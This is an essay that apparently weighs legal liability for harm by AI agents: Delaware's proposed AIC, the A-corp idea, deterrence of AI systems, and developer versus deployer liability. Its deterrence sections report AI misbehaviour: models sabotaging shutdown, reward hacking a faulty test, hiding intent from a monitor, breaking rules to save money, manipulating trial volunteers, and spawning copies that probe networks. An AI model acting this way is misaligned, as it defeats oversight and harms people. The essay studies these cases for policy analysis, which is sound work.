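| The member, for what it did itself | Carelessness in choosing, configuring or supervising the agent | The warehouse must prove fault and causation |
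| The model's developer | Negligence or a defective product, under existing law | The warehouse must trace the harm to the model |

The claim against the AIC is the easiest to start, and the draft removes one obstacle to it, the AI agent's lack of legal intent. That lack is a problem for claims that require intent, as it is for the extension of employers' liability that the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It would also presume that the agent and the AIC knew any fact the agent could derive from its training. For a model trained on much of the public internet, that might cover almost anything published about a risk.

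A Delaware presumption would help with state claims such as fraud or trespass, but probably not with the federal hacking statute, since a state cannot change the elements of a federal offence. The draft also sets no standard of care for an AI manager, so a court hearing a negligence claim would have to decide whether to compare the agent with a careful human, a typical AI agent or the best one available.

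Claims against the member for the AIC's acts depend on some unusual drafting. If the AIC had adequate capital when the harm occurred, the warehouse cannot make the member pay by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent. If the AIC had too little, the warehouse can make those arguments but still has to win on them, because too little capital doesn't by itself make the member liable.

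The exceptions for misconduct apply however much money the AIC has, and they are broader than they sound. The draft counts a violation as "willful" if the violator should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is close to ordinary carelessness. The member is also liable if it allowed business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Breaking into a warehouse's computers is not part of booking freight, so the broker's liability would depend on whether it should have noticed. This gives a member a good reason to watch what its agent does.

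The AIC must reimburse its member for sums the member has to pay because of its position, unless the member breached its duties to the AIC or took money out improperly. A member that lost a case to one victim could therefore claim the money back from the AIC and compete with other victims for what was left in the fund.

The draft leaves several claims as they are. A member can still be liable under other law for their own conduct, so the warehouse could argue that the broker gave the agent access it didn't need or ignored earlier warnings. The provisions don't protect whoever trained the model or built the agent unless that firm is also the member, and then only as an owner. Ordinary tort law largely governs harm from general-purpose models in the United States, as the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan explains, and would continue to do so.

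There is also no rule for dividing a loss between an AIC and a developer. The applicable state tort law would determine the division. Where liability is several-only, a court could assign part of the loss to the AIC and reduce what the developer owed, even though the drafters did not intend to protect developers.

### Records of what the agent did

The AI manager and the member must each document all their actions in a signed record. The participant must keep all records of the test for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, and under the draft these include all of the agent's inputs and outputs. A victim with access to the records could see which instruction, tool or permission led to the harm. The records would be as useful in a claim against the member or the developer as in one against the AIC, and they may help victims more than a modest fund would.

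One gap is that when an AIC dissolves and publishes a notice to people with claims against it, they may have up to three years to sue, and the participant could lawfully have deleted the records by then. The other is that the member owes later claimants no more than the AIC assets it has received since dissolution, so the fund may already be spent when slow-emerging harm comes to light.

The other gap is in public access. Quinn notes that the draft would exempt many of the records that firms submit to regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law. A victim might still be able to demand the AIC's own copies in a lawsuit, since the exemption covers the files the state holds. But journalists, researchers and potential victims could not use the exempt files to find out beforehand which agents had come close to causing harm.

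### The sponsors' argument and their interests

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the main public case for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that AI agents will run businesses whether or not the law is ready, and that several states' laws already do not clearly prevent this. In their view, an AIC would make an agent "legible to law" by giving it a registered identity, a log of its actions and capital to pay damages. They expect the activity to move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach if the United States offers no accountable form. A temporary trial would let legislators see the results before deciding on permanent rules. They add that people disputed earlier legal forms, including the modern corporation, before adopting them widely.

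Both authors have a stake in the outcome. John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads a partnership with the state to develop the framework for companies to take part. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, Norm Ai sells AI compliance software, and a new class of closely supervised companies would be a natural market for it. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee that admits firms and would set the minimum capital.

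The state would collect $1,000 a year from each AIC. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new entity form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of those revenues. An official who wants many AICs to register has a reason to keep the minimum capital low, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

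The sponsors are most convincing on evidence and identification, and less so when they suggest that responsibility is currently missing. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told colleagues that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to trading platforms and that no party is clearly accountable when the agents' transactions go wrong. But a bank that connects an agent to its trading platform is an obvious defendant with plenty of money. The systems that leave victims with nobody to sue are the ones Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain called wolves, and nobody will apply to register those in Delaware. An AIC needs an identified owner who can prove that it has capital and swear that it can shut the agent down, and such owners are already the easiest to sue. People who would prefer an anonymous network abroad have little reason to apply.

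### Too much protection or too little

James Comer, a Republican from Kentucky who chairs the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation of the plan on 26 October 2026. The headline of the press release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to the "Potential for Harm" and a "Lack of Transparency". Comer wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He is concerned that putting an AI agent in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful acts, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

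Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related criticism in the *Financial Times*, calling the shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

Supporters can answer Comer that owners remain liable for their own carelessness, for fraud, for violations they should have recognised, and for business outside the stated purpose. They can add that the AIC, unlike an ordinary company, has to hold capital. These are good replies to the claim that owners would escape liability altogether. But if the owner was reasonably careful, the agent caused a loss much larger than the AIC's assets, and a court read the duty to add capital narrowly, the victim would bear the rest of the loss.

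The reply is weaker on transparency. The Attorney General sits on the committee, and other agencies may see the records. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports are optional.

Ann Lipton, a corporate law professor, has the opposite doubt. *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that she questions whether an AIC would give owners the protection its drafters intend. The text offers grounds for such a doubt. The duty to add capital could cancel the shield, because after any large accident that the AIC cannot pay for, a victim can argue that it lacked "sufficient capital" for its business. And the notice that an AIC must give its counterparties describes the shield as applying "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation". The warehouse was not in any transaction, so its lawyers could argue that the shield doesn't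 bind it. They would have a reasonable case, because those words appear in the chapter on the sandbox, and the chapter on AICs is subject to that chapter.

In an ordinary company, managers and employees make most of the decisions that lead to an accident, and a shareholder may know nothing about them. An AIC may have no human staff. Its member chose the agent, wrote the statement of purpose and can change the agent's abilities, so almost any human mistake in running the AIC will be the member's own, and the liability shield doesn't cover the member's own mistakes.

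The drafters reply that no company form protects owners from their own wrongs, and that the AIC is meant only to stop liability that comes automatically with ownership. If so, Lipton's doubt is bad news for firms hoping for immunity but ought to reassure Comer, because the features that make the shield unreliable for owners also leave victims with someone besides the AIC to sue.

An AI system's owners can already form a limited liability company in Delaware, and a funded legal entity would require them to put in more money. This answers a question John Jenkins himself raises about why anyone would want a legal entity that protects "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

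### What an ordinary company already offers

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who did most of the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that the AIC's shield is "like any limited liability company". The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* also describes it as the same kind of limited liability that owners of traditional companies have. The comparison is broadly right about the shield, but an AIC differs from a limited liability company in most other ways that would matter to the warehouse.

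| | Ordinary Delaware LLC that runs an AI agent | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | No legal minimum | A minimum set by the Secretary of State, which the member must maintain |
| Owner's identity | The public formation document need not name the owner | The public formation document names the member |
| Records | No special duty to log the agent's actions | A signed record of each action |
| The agent's knowledge and intent | An open question | A court presumes both |
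| Claim that the company was merely the owner's instrument | A court may accept it, though this is rare | Not available if the AIC had adequate capital |
| State regulation | Applies in full | The committee may suspend particular rules |

Most of these differences favour the victim. The owner's main gain is in the fifth row. Veil piercing is unpredictable for ordinary companies, and Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh write on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that "no one knows when or why" it will happen. The draft would replace some of that uncertainty with a test that the owner can meet in advance by putting in a minimum amount of money. This is probably a good exchange for victims if the minimum is high, because a dependable $250,000 is worth more than a remote chance of collecting from the owner, but a minimum of $5,000 would give them almost nothing in return for that chance.

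The exchange is also voluntary, so under the draft a firm could still run an AI agent through a thinly funded LLC. It would choose the AIC only if greater certainty and relief from some regulations were worth the cost of the required capital, record-keeping and supervision. Since an AIC must have enough capital for its particular business, that cost should be highest for firms whose agents could do the most damage, which would give them the strongest reason to stay with the LLC. To guarantee victims a fund, Delaware would have to apply the capital rule to every company that an AI agent runs, whatever its legal form.

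## The case for making AI systems themselves respond to liability

A company's fund can compensate victims even if the AI agent running the company ignores it. Some scholars hope liability can also change how the agent behaves. If an agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, the threat of losing them might make the agent itself careful, even when people oversee it little or not at all.

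Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the fullest case for holding AI systems themselves liable in *How to Count AIs*. They ask readers to imagine a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder under a legal system that can punish only Wal-Mart. The company can screen and supervise its staff, but it cannot know everyone's plans or watch everyone all day. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the murder simply by not committing it. They argue that AI agents also make decisions that no human reviews, in pursuit of goals that no human fully controls. Their argument needs only that these systems act to bring about particular results and change course when their incentives change, and they do not claim that the systems are conscious or feel fear.

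Comparing an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee understates how much people can shape the agent's behavior. A developer can, roughly speaking, retrain a model's character and test it on its first day's work ten thousand times before deploying it, which Wal-Mart cannot do with an employee.

### Which AI did it

Before a court can penalise an AI system, it has to decide what counts as the system. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, queries another company's model and deploys small open-source models to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small models stopped running long ago, and nobody recognises the copy that authorised the route.

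In the paper's terms, "thin" identification means finding the human behind each action. "Thick" identification means working out which AI systems share a set of goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. The paper's example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna can confess to everything and give her money to Betty, so the law has to punish both.

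Two copies of a model may both have the goal of getting a customer's flight booked, regardless of which one books it, or each may have the goal of booking it itself. An agent can also keep running while its owner replaces its model, instructions and memory one after another. Researchers cannot reliably read an agent's goals from its model's internal numbers.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and identified humans own. It would have much the same legal powers as the company in Delaware's draft bill, but they think the law should eventually require an A-corp for any AI agent that takes significant actions in public. Businesses and platforms would have to check an agent's registration, and might share its liability if they didn't.

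The owner gives an AI manager a cryptographic key, which produces signatures that others can verify but not forge. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other AI systems, such as to inspect a network without changing it or to spend up to $100. Each signed action can be traced to the A-corp and its owner. The A-corp cannot escape liability by arguing that a subordinate system exceeded its role, because the law recognises no actor below the A-corp.

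This works well for purchases and contracts, since a seller can refuse an unsigned order. Like Delaware's rule on counterparties, it does little about break-ins, because an intruder has no reason to sign anything. Investigators would still have to trace the intruder by other means.

The risk of losing money is supposed to make an A-corp's manager careful. An AI system needs resources to achieve any goal, and it cannot run at all without computing power. Damages would shrink the A-corp's resources, so a manager with goals of its own should take precautions, audit its subordinates and give broad powers only to systems that share its goals. Managers will sometimes misjudge this. Their A-corps are expected to lose their money and disappear, leaving A-corps that each pursue coherent goals and respond to liability. Nobody would need to settle how many AI agents there are, because each A-corp would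 count as one.

The selection argument is the weaker half. Selection favours whatever preserves the fund, and avoiding detection preserves it as well as taking care does. Selection also works through failures, and each failure may harm someone. Arbel and colleagues list "catastrophic one-shot harms" among the objections they will address, but do not discuss them in their section on objections.

### Who would still be liable for an A-corp

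An A-corp's owners could lose their whole stake in it. Arbel and colleagues rely on existing law for any further liability. A court could pierce the corporate veil and hold owners personally liable if they gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its assets with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners would also be liable for wrongs they ordered and for deals they authorised the A-corp to negotiate on their behalf. Anyone who negligently created a harmful AI system, which could include its developer, would remain liable for that negligence.

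The paper favours limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register. It also argues that making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented "supplies no deterrence". This claim is too strong, because an owner who pays for every accident still has a reason to run the agent less.

### Foreseeing the penalty

For liability to deter an AI system, the system must foresee the penalty, value what it would lose and be able to act differently. Current models can take a penalty into account when someone describes it to them. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play a company's purchasing chatbot, with instructions to keep costs down. A state rule required the company to use a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking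 the rule saved $2,400.

When the prompt gave the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt also included an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the audit became likely and the fine rose to $7,200. Five models stayed at 100% even with the small fine. Each percentage is rough because it comes from at most 25 usable runs, but Gemini's swing is far too large to be noise.

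Once Gemini was given the size of the fine, it behaved much as an economist would predict. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance, the expected fine is $240, a tenth of the saving. The small fine deterred Gemini less than no fine did, because it turned a prohibition into a cost. An A-corp with little to lose might have the same effect on its manager.

News of enforcement also raised compliance. When the researchers told the models that another company had been fined, compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast under weak enforcement rose from 8% to 92%. Deadlines lowered compliance, and no model complied more than 9% of the time when the rule was worded neutrally, the fine was small and the request was urgent.

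*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found much less foresight in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which are older and smaller than the models that now run most agents. When people play a ten-round game in which they pay into a shared pot, they gradually pay less. The models paid the same or more as the game went on, and they did not pay less in the last round even when told it was the last. They seemed to follow a fixed habit for that type of game.

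### Having something to lose

In the purchasing experiment, the company would have paid any fine, and the chatbot had nothing of its own to lose. There is much less evidence that AI systems protect their own resources. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed and they would never run again.

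That both supports and weakens the case for deterrence, since a system that will sabotage its own shutdown might also hide evidence to protect its fund. The paper argues that an AI system that can lawfully build up assets has less reason to turn to crime, and that other A-corps would help stop those that did. It cites no experiment that tests this.

A harder problem, which the authors raise in a footnote, is that the A-corp's profits belong to its human owner. If the AI manager wants something the owner doesn't, the owner may prefer to take the money out and close the company. The authors suggest that the owner might instead let a successful manager spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. But if the manager wants only what the owner wants, damages matter to it only because they matter to the owner. Holding the AI system liable therefore adds a new incentive only when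 the two disagree, which is when the owner has the least reason to leave the manager any money.

The delay also matters, because the agent that deleted the warehouse's records might finish its work in minutes, while a court might award damages two years later, when a different model manages the A-corp. Penalties could also be cheap to escape. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers revoking an offending agent's registration and seizing its assets, and asks whether its operator should then be able to create a new agent. If the operator can, deregistration costs it little more than the fee and capital for the replacement.

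### Acting differently

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents behave better after seeing another agent's misconduct rejected or punished. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, mostly running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests that checked each program was faulty and failed every correct solution. Agents could accept the failure or report the fault, but some cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat in a shared record that marked it as accepted.

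Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, which came closer to a legal penalty, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate who cheated. After that, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

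This result suggests that punishing one A-corp may not deter others, but it is a weak test of the proposal. The added line did not specify the penalty, the agents had no assets, and the record showed them the only way to pass. News of another company's fine was a far more effective deterrent in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because those models were already counting costs.

Vaid's agents could change their behaviour without retraining. In teams where one member had cheated and the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat warning from an honest teammate, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. The agents responded more to being told what was allowed than to news of a punishment.

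Habits also faded when one agent replaced another. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record. A lesson learned from a penalty might fade just as quickly unless the A-corp's records preserved it.

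Another obstacle is that an agent may leave its teammates to deal with a danger. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either one agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. On two older models, the gap was 5 points or less.

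Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, averaged across the models. Three behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of that gain: testing the whole system, noticing the harm and trying to fix it. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not raise the share as much. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. On a second task, a news recommender, the lead helped less consistently without a specification.

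These results support Arbel and colleagues' belief that it matters which AI system is responsible. They also point to a risk for A-corps, because a manager that gives each subordinate a narrow job and narrow permissions has built a team much like the ordinary one, in which no member checked the work as a whole. But the safety lead became careful without facing any penalty. If an instruction and enough authority can make an AI system careful, an owner can get that benefit without making the system liable.

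### Penalties that work through people

Blycha and colleagues doubt that a penalty affects an AI agent directly. Sanctions work on people through their bodies, assets and feelings. An AI agent has none of these in the usual sense, so a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on what it does next. On this view, damages against an A-corp change behaviour only when the owner responds to the loss by rewriting the instructions or switching models, or when the developer retrains the model to keep its customers.

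Other writers look to the design of AI systems. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal to place legal duties on AI agents without granting them rights, but the proposal relies heavily on building the agents to refuse unlawful orders. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions on AI agents, including confiscating their assets and modifying them. Modification would work on a system indifferent to money, but it amounts to people repairing the system.

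Vaid's results give this view some support. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though it faced no penalty, and Vaid thinks alignment training may partly explain why. Training can also backfire. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues in which models trained under a monitor that read their reasoning kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to cheat.

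Some evidence supports the other view. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that enforcing rules while AI agents traded in simulated markets reduced collusion, compared with no rules or a prohibition in the prompt alone. The models in the purchasing experiment also changed their behaviour when the penalties changed, but they were saving their employer's money, as instructed, so that result is compatible with both views.

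An experiment could test whether a penalty affects an AI system directly or only through the people who train and instruct it. Researchers would put the same model, with the same instructions, in charge of many simulated A-corps, and guarantee that the owner and developer would lose nothing from an accident. In half of the A-corps, an accident would drain the fund that the AI manager needed for its later work. If those managers took more precautions than the others before anyone retrained or re-instructed them, the penalty would be affecting the AI system directly. If they became more careful only after people intervened, Blycha and colleagues would be right. In that case, moving liability to an A-corp would weaken the incentive for people to intervene, which is the only incentive that works.

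### What courts would expect of supervisors

If AI systems can be deterred, however, courts might expect less of the humans who supervise them. A careful AI system leaves less harm for a supervisor to prevent, so Learned Hand's test would justify less spending on supervision.

Suppose the freight broker's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a human reviewer who costs $30,000 would halve it. The reviewer prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so a court should call the broker careless for not having one. If the risk to the A-corp's fund makes the agent careful enough to cut the chance to 4%, the reviewer would prevent only $20,000 of expected harm, which is less than the reviewer costs, so the broker can reasonably do without one. But a court might wrongly believe the agent is this careful. The broker then drops the reviewer while the chance stays at 10%, and expected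 harm is $100,000 instead of $50,000. Courts could easily make this mistake, given how much the response to a penalty varied between models and with the wording of a rule.

Some supporters of making AI systems themselves liable would welcome looser supervision. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects to making an agent's human sponsor fully liable because sponsors would "maintain tight control", limiting what agents can do. It recommends starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually to insurance and to collateral that the agents post themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts the agent among the parties that could bear a loss, but warns that any party able to reduce harm will invest too little in doing so if it would bear none of the loss. This warning applies to supervisors as well as to AI agents.

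Arbel and colleagues answer that limited liability is still liability. They want the law to be able to hold AI agents liable "either in addition to or instead of" the people behind them. They also urge courts to develop rules of human responsibility "aggressively", with little tolerance for owners who manipulate the corporate form. Versions of their article differ on how firm the owners' duty would be. In one, owners "could" face responsibility when they might reasonably have prevented the harm, while in the version published through the Institute for Law & AI, they "would".

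The reply works only if judges reject a claim that the article itself makes, that humans often cannot practicably monitor their AI agents. The article's case for A-corps rests on that claim, and a careless owner's lawyer would repeat it in court. The article also allows for a stronger answer, because it would accept unlimited liability for owners if experience showed that limited liability was too lenient. If owners were also strictly liable for whatever the A-corp did, no court would have to decide how much supervision was reasonable. Owners would then lose their main reason to register voluntarily, so the law would have to make registration compulsory from the start.

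## The cases for making the developer pay first, making the deployer pay first, or leaving it to contract

Whether or not a legislature creates AI entities, it has to decide which people and companies a victim can sue. Some writers would make the developer pay first, some would make the deployer pay first, and others would let the two firms decide by contract. The choice matters because whoever pays first can try to pass the cost on, but often fails.

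### Liability for careful developers

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compared OpenAI's agents to employees, wants developers to pay for harm even if they took every standard precaution. He objects to negligence mainly because courts examine too little of what a defendant did. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines running someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk. It wouldn't ask whether he needed such a large car, or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have trained or released the model at all.

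Standard testing may not be good enough. Suppose someone bypasses a model's safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks a developer that had done all the standard testing would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay, so it would have a reason to invent better safeguards or delay the release until somebody did.

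Anthropic had told California legislators in a letter that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and this contributed to the catastrophe. Weil replied in 2024 that following best practices doesn't make a product safe when nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Anthropic had described AI safety as "a nascent field" in the same letter.

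Weil responds to critics who fear that liability will hurt innovation by arguing that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay prices that cover the damages, and development will continue at roughly the same pace. Liability would slow development only when the expected damages came close to the benefits, which is when society should want developers to hesitate.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Kyle Logue would also abandon fault, but only for physical injuries, such as those from self-driving cars and medical AI. Manufacturers and deployers would bear the cost of all such injuries. He would place liability on the cheapest cost avoider that it can deter, which rules out consumers, partly because cognitive biases keep them from responding to the threat of damages. His argument supports making firms pay before users do, but it doesn't settle whether the developer or a business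 that deploys its product should pay first.

### Charging for near misses

Strict liability does little to prevent a disaster that no company could pay for. Weil's example is an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance, so the developer would lose no more if the death toll doubled.

He would therefore have courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. In his example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those people, and punitive damages would also make the companies pay for the risk they took in building and using a system that deceives people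 to reach its goals, since a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. The Institute for Law & AI has published the same argument, applied to deployers as well as developers.

The size of the award depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost *C* and *n* near misses occur for each one, an award of *C/n* per near miss makes the developer's expected payments equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. Suppose *C* is $10 trillion and a court could collect at most $50 billion from the developer in one case. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, each award would be $10 billion, which the developer could pay. With ten, each award would be $1 trillion, and the court could collect 5% of it. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that at ten to one, punitive damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks.

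A court would have to estimate both numbers with very little evidence. If the experts in a case estimated *n* at anywhere from ten to a million, the largest award they could justify would be 100,000 times the smallest. Weil wants technical researchers to develop better ways to estimate such risks.

A court can also add punitive damages only to a claim that somebody brings. The break-in at Hugging Face was a plausible near miss, but the company did not sue. The system that worries Weil most would behave well until it could break free of human control, so it would produce few or no near misses. If such systems turned out to be likely, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as for new drugs.

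He concedes that liability has other limits. It gives a developer too little reason to fund safety research that benefits its rivals as much as itself. It also cannot hold a developer responsible for publishing technical details that push competitors into careless releases. Developers might also move abroad, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that victims may then struggle to enforce a judgment.

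### A broader duty of care

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends keeping negligence as the main rule for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots and agents. He calls this a "qualified defense" because he thinks courts would have to extend negligence law considerably.

One reason is that a negligence rule takes better account of benefits to people who never pay the developer. For example, a developer might expect to earn $8 million from a new model that would cause $10 million of harm even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. The model would also bring outsiders $5 million of benefits, perhaps through research that anyone can use. Society would gain $3 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $2 million by releasing the model,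 so it would withhold it. Under negligence, a developer that took those precautions would not have to pay for the harm, so it would release the model.

Without the outside benefits, the model would leave society $2 million worse off. Strict liability would still stop the release, and negligence would still allow it. Weil's claim that liability slows AI only when it should is therefore right if developers can charge for most of the good their models do, but Ramakrishnan has the better argument if they can't. The share they can charge for probably varies a good deal between, say, a medical research tool and a companion chatbot.

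Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. The first would let people recover damages for economic or emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. American negligence law often denies damages to people who have lost only money, which could be a serious obstacle for a business such as the warehouse.

The second is a "malfunction doctrine", borrowed from the law on defective products. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. For example, Hugging Face would not have to identify the precaution that OpenAI neglected, because breaking into another company's computers closely resembles a crime. A jury could still decide that the developer had been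 careful enough. Even so, the doctrine would bring Ramakrishnan's rule closer to Weil's in the cases that have caused most alarm, since many jurors would take the break-in itself as a sign of carelessness.

He doesn't think any liability rule is enough. Developers know more than anyone else about the dangers of their models, but the threat of being sued discourages them from investigating those dangers and disclosing what they find. He concludes that relying on liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need powers to check developers' work before harm occurs. His objection applies especially to punitive damages for near misses, because an engineer's frank memo about a near miss could become the main evidence in a case worth billions.

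### What the deployer knows

The case for making the deployer pay first is that it knows where the AI system will work and can watch it there. The freight broker knows that a deleted booking can leave a truckload of food with nowhere to go. The developer sells the same agent to florists and accountants, some of whom need to delete thousands of records a day. The broker can add an approval step in an afternoon, whereas the developer would first have to find out which deletions matter to which customers. Only the broker can also limit the risk by giving the agent less work.

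Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, applies this reasoning to finance in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. He opposes a Senate bill, the FAIRR Act, that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He argues that a brokerage firm can avoid violations more cheaply than the company that built a general-purpose model, because the firm has its own compliance staff. Even an amateur investor can buy legal advice about one planned trade for less than a provider would spend guarding against every possible violation. Solowey also expects regulators and plaintiffs to pursue the provider whenever they can because it has more money, leaving it to pay for its customers' violations.

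He is convincing about the brokerage firm but less so about the amateur, because he compares one user's legal bill with the cost of a programme that protects everyone. Suppose 100,000 people trade with the help of a model and legal advice costs each of them $500, or $50 million in all. If the provider could block the most common violations for $5 million, it could prevent them much more cheaply than the users could.

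His argument also works better when a user asks for something unlawful than when an agent breaks the law on its own initiative. Legal advice would not have helped the man in Australia, who had only asked his agent for a place in a fitness class. The developer was better placed to stop its agent from hacking, and could do so for every customer at once.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses law and economics to argue that AI does not need a new system of liability. It holds that AI agents largely resemble other products, so existing tort law, with some refinements, should govern both developers and deployers. The rule also has to reflect how much control the victim had, since someone who chooses to ride in an autonomous car has some influence over the risk, while a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved in their treatment. AI poses special difficulties mainly when a system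 is very complex or brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it, which is also one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence.

One of Herbosch's refinements would move liability towards the developer by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle. American law imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, but courts generally judge a product's design more leniently, by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Under Herbosch's approach, a developer that trained a diagnostic tool on too few scans of children could be liable for a child's misdiagnosis, however carefully it had designed the software. A hospital that ignored warnings about using the tool on children could still be liable for its own negligence.

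### Bargains between developer and deployer

If the developer and deployer can bargain, which one the law makes liable may matter less than these arguments suggest. Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, applies an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. The two firms can divide the cost by contract, and under the right conditions they will take the same precautions whichever one is liable.

The broker's agent had a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a $30,000 human reviewer would halve that risk. Suppose a safeguard that only the developer can add would also halve it for $30,000. If the developer has to compensate the warehouse, it adds the safeguard to save money. If the broker has to pay, it can offer the developer $40,000 to add the safeguard, and each firm gains $10,000. The warehouse gets the same protection under both rules, but the broker pays more for the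 agent under the second.

The bargain works only if the firms can negotiate cheaply, know the risk, and can pay the damages. Otherwise, a liable broker may offer less than the safeguard costs.

| Situation | Most that the broker would offer for the $30,000 safeguard |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | $50,000 |
| Negotiating costs the broker $25,000 | $25,000 |
| The broker thinks the yearly chance is 2%, and that the safeguard would halve it | $10,000 |
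| The broker has only $100,000 with which to pay damages | $5,000 |

The developer adds the safeguard only in the first case. In the other three, making the developer liable would produce a better result if it knew the risk and could pay. But a similar problem arises when only the broker can take the best precaution, such as adding an approval step. A liable developer would then have to negotiate with thousands of customers and check that each kept its promise.

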